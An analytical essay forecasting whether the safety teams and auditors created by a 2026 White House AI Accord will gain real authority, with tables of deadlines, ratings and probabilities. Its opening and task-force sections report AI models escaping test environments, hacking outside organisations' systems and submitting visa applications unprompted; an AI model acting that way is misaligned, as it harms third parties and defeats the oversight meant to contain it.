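*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August Meta became the third major AI company to disclose a breach during safety testing. The Accord responds fairly directly to these incidents by asking companies to make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

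So the new teams and auditors at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are reactive safety bodies. The label fits those at Google, Nvidia and SpaceX less well, because Mascellino links the run of disclosures only to the first three companies. A company that joined because its competitors were in trouble may lose interest sooner.

The companies also wanted the public's trust. Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the same White House meeting dealt with local opposition to data centres.

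### What the teams and auditors may decide

The Accord is one page of text and a page of signatures. In Mascellino's summary it has four layers.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
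3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Neither the team nor the auditor can delay a release or stop a test. The board committee comes closest to having the power to decide, since it is supposed to "ensure" that fixes happen. If managers refuse to fix a fault, the team can only report it and rely on the directors to act. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people at OpenAI could already raise warnings but could not make executives act on them.

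On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company is to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
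| Bring minimum standards for the controls into force | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

The companies will hire an auditor but only "aim" to have the board committee meet, although that committee is the only body with a duty to see that problems get fixed. As Stan points out, auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all five deadlines before any auditor had examined a model.

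The auditor's task has become less clear since September. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. A White House statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the team and the auditor a much bigger job, "to monitor model safety". An auditor with the narrower task could truthfully approve controls that work as designed but were designed to catch the wrong things.

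### Who hires, who pays and who reads the findings

The companies hire the auditors. Neither Mascellino's summary nor the Reuters report mentions who inside a company picks the auditor, who pays, how long the contract lasts or who can end it. Presumably the company pays, since it hires the auditor.

It matters whether management or the board committee controls the auditor's contract. Since 2002, the law has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a committee of independent directors appoint, pay and oversee the auditor of their accounts. Under the Accord, the board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the published terms don't give it control over the auditor's contract.

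The findings go to that committee. The published terms don't require anyone to share them with the government or the public. This is the biggest difference from a corporate integrity agreement, under which the authorities get a report every year.

A company that does nothing faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would take a legal risk, because American consumer law forbids deceiving the public. Admitting to a missed deadline would be less risky, so companies have some reason to announce as little as possible.

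### What the companies already have

All six companies have the same December deadlines, and the Reuters report doesn't identify any that had already met one. Each company's starting position therefore has to come from earlier public information.

OpenAI has most of the oversight arrangements the Accord calls for. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can veto releases, and it has engaged four outside assessors for pilots. But the SSC is part of the nonprofit's board, not the company's, and most of its members also sat on the company's board when last counted, so it is unclear whether it counts as the Accord's "independent committee". Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Meta has an independent assessor under its settlement with the FTC, but that assessor examines privacy, not whether a model can break into other companies' systems. It is unclear from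 the December statement how far Google, Nvidia and SpaceX have got.

The six companies already followed several of the Accord's recommended practices, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Auditors can also start from at least one existing standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025. The companies will therefore probably meet the deadlines, and some will probably do so by renaming an existing group. Renaming a team would add nothing to safety work, so a forecaster should ask what the team can do in January that the same people couldn't do in November.

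### The ratings

The founding ratings depend on the Accord and the December dates alone. A question mark shows that a rating rests on missing information.

| Measure | Internal teams | External auditors | What could change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | 0 | 0 | A company policy or contract that requires a public answer or lets the body delay something |
| Budget | 0? | 1? | The team's budget, or the auditor's fee and who sets it |
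| Continuity | 0 | 0? | The length of the auditor's contract and who can end it |

The document's omissions are stronger evidence about decision rights than about budgets. The one page doesn't mention a power to delay releases, so it hasn't granted one, and both zeros for decision rights are fairly firm. But a team may well have money that nobody has announced. The team gets a 0 for budget because a company can form one by reassigning staff, without setting aside any money. The auditor gets a 1 because it will presumably earn a fee, which the company sets and can cut.

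The team's 0 for continuity is also firm, because managers can reorganise their own employees whenever they like. The auditor's 0 is less certain, because some company may sign a three-year contract that only the independent directors could end, and that would deserve a higher score.

These ratings are for a typical signatory. Each of the six companies will write its own documents, so by February their teams may deserve quite different ratings.

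### Whether the government will press the companies

The best reason for optimism is that the government has more power over these companies than the Accord suggests. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in the same month the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls. It then worked with the company on security before the models came back. After that, AI companies could no longer assume they were free to refuse voluntary arrangements.

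The government also buys AI, so it could require an audit in its contracts. A company that dropped its auditor would lose those sales. The published deadlines include no such condition, but adding one wouldn't require a new law.

The task force has shown some willingness to act. It took its first "action" in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders is the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which has spent years trying to hold Meta to its privacy promises.

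But power over releases helps the teams and auditors only if the government treats companies that have them better than companies that don't. Nothing public suggests it does. In June the government was concerned about the security of particular models, so having an auditor might not have spared Anthropic. The framework for reviewing new models was still secret when Fortune reported on it in August, so outsiders couldn't tell whether an audit counted in a company's favour.

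The threat of a law is weak too. British drug companies followed the Dunlop Committee's advice while the government was openly preparing legislation. The Accord states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. On the day he signed it, Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails, Rugaber and colleagues report. Part of the task force's job is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

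A discouraging precedent dates from July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Some commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems, but Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would do the auditing or who would hold the companies to account. Three years later, the same four have promised outside auditors again. The new promise is better because it comes with dates and a board committee, but it still doesn't settle who will hold the companies to account.

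The government could probably make these bodies matter if it wanted to, but there is little sign so far that it does. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. That may be too strong, since a private audit that directors take seriously could still find real faults. But it is a good reason not to count the Accord as regulation.

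### The chance of a decision right in two years

The exact question is how likely it is that a company picked at random from the six on 31 December 2028 will have a team that is still active and has a decision right of at least 1. A decision right of at least 1 means that the company must answer the team's findings in public or that the team can delay something. The same question applies to the auditor.

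The safety teams and auditors both start at 0 on decision rights. To have real authority, they need to survive and also gain a power that the Accord didn't give them.

| Step | Team | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate: 7% yearly risk of closing, as for New Deal organisations in their first five years | 86% | 86% |
| No law protects the body and closing it costs little, so the yearly risk rises to 20% | 64% | 64% |
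| Reasons to keep it lower the yearly risk to 12% for the team and 18% for the auditor | 77% | 67% |
| The company may never really create it (95% and 85% chance that it does) | 74% | 57% |
| It must gain a decision right (25% and 20% chance if it is still active) | 18% | 11% |

Only the first row comes from data. In the third, the team is rated higher than the auditor because a company that trains advanced models needs people to run its controls anyway, while an auditor's contract can lapse without anyone noticing. The auditor is also less likely to exist at all, because a company can set up a team in an afternoon but has to find an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract by 31 December.

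The last row matters most but has the weakest evidence. Of six bodies that started at 0 for decision rights, only OpenAI's SSC and the FDA's DSB later gained some, and the DSB's new right covered only one narrow type of dispute. Axon's board, OpenAI's well-being council, and the councils at Twitter and Twitch never gained any. The true share is probably lower than two in six, since the SSC attracts attention partly because it succeeded.

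With more pessimistic assumptions (a 90 percent chance of creation, a 20 percent yearly risk and a 15 percent chance of gaining a right), the team's figure falls to 9 percent. With more optimistic ones (98, 7 and 40 percent, respectively), it rises to 34 percent. Similar changes give 4 and 31 percent for the auditor. A reasonable range is therefore 10 to 35 percent for a team and 5 to 30 percent for an auditor.

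The bodies are much more likely to exist than to have power. The central estimates are that about three in four teams and more than half of the auditors will still be active at the end of 2028. Each team has an 18 percent chance of gaining a decision right, but the chance that at least one of the six does is far higher. It would be about 70 percent if the six were independent, but the real figure is lower because the same president, laws and scandals affect them all.

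Lewis found that federal agencies were more likely to close when the presidency changed parties. That danger mostly falls outside the two years, because the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the period ends. Until then, the likelier threat is that this administration loses interest.

### Signs to watch

The first three dates below come from the White House's plans, and the next two are convenient times to check. The third is approximate. The task force reportedly has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October, or about 12 February if counted from mid-October, when it adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

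| Date | Raises the estimate | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A company names its auditor and publishes the length of the contract and who can end it. | A company gives an existing team or evaluator a new title and no new powers. |
| 31 January 2027 | A company's minimum standards require a test or release to wait until its team confirms a fix. | The standards stay secret, or the board committees haven't met. |
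| First half of February 2027 | The task force proposes making audits a legal duty or a condition of federal contracts. | The task force treats the Accord as sufficient. |
| 30 June 2027 | An auditor has finished an assessment and the company has answered it in public. | No auditor has finished anything. |
| 29 September 2027, the first anniversary | Companies renew their auditors' contracts after critical findings. | A company replaces a critical auditor or merges its team into a product group. |
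| The next serious incident | The team or auditor knew before the public did, and the company delayed something on its advice. | The company investigates without involving either. |

Some of these signs matter much more than others. News that a company has hired an auditor would raise the auditor's figure only from 11 to about 13 percent, because the 11 percent is already based on most companies hiring one. A contract that obliged the company to publish the auditor's findings and respond to them would raise the figure to around 60 percent, even allowing for a one in ten chance that the company later drops the duty. Journalists will probably give more attention to the hiring than to the contract.

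If a company has not announced an auditor by 1 January, the estimate should fall only slightly, because the company may have hired one in December and not mention it until spring. If it still can't name its auditor by the end of June, when an auditor hired on time would have had six months to work, it is safer to assume that it has none.
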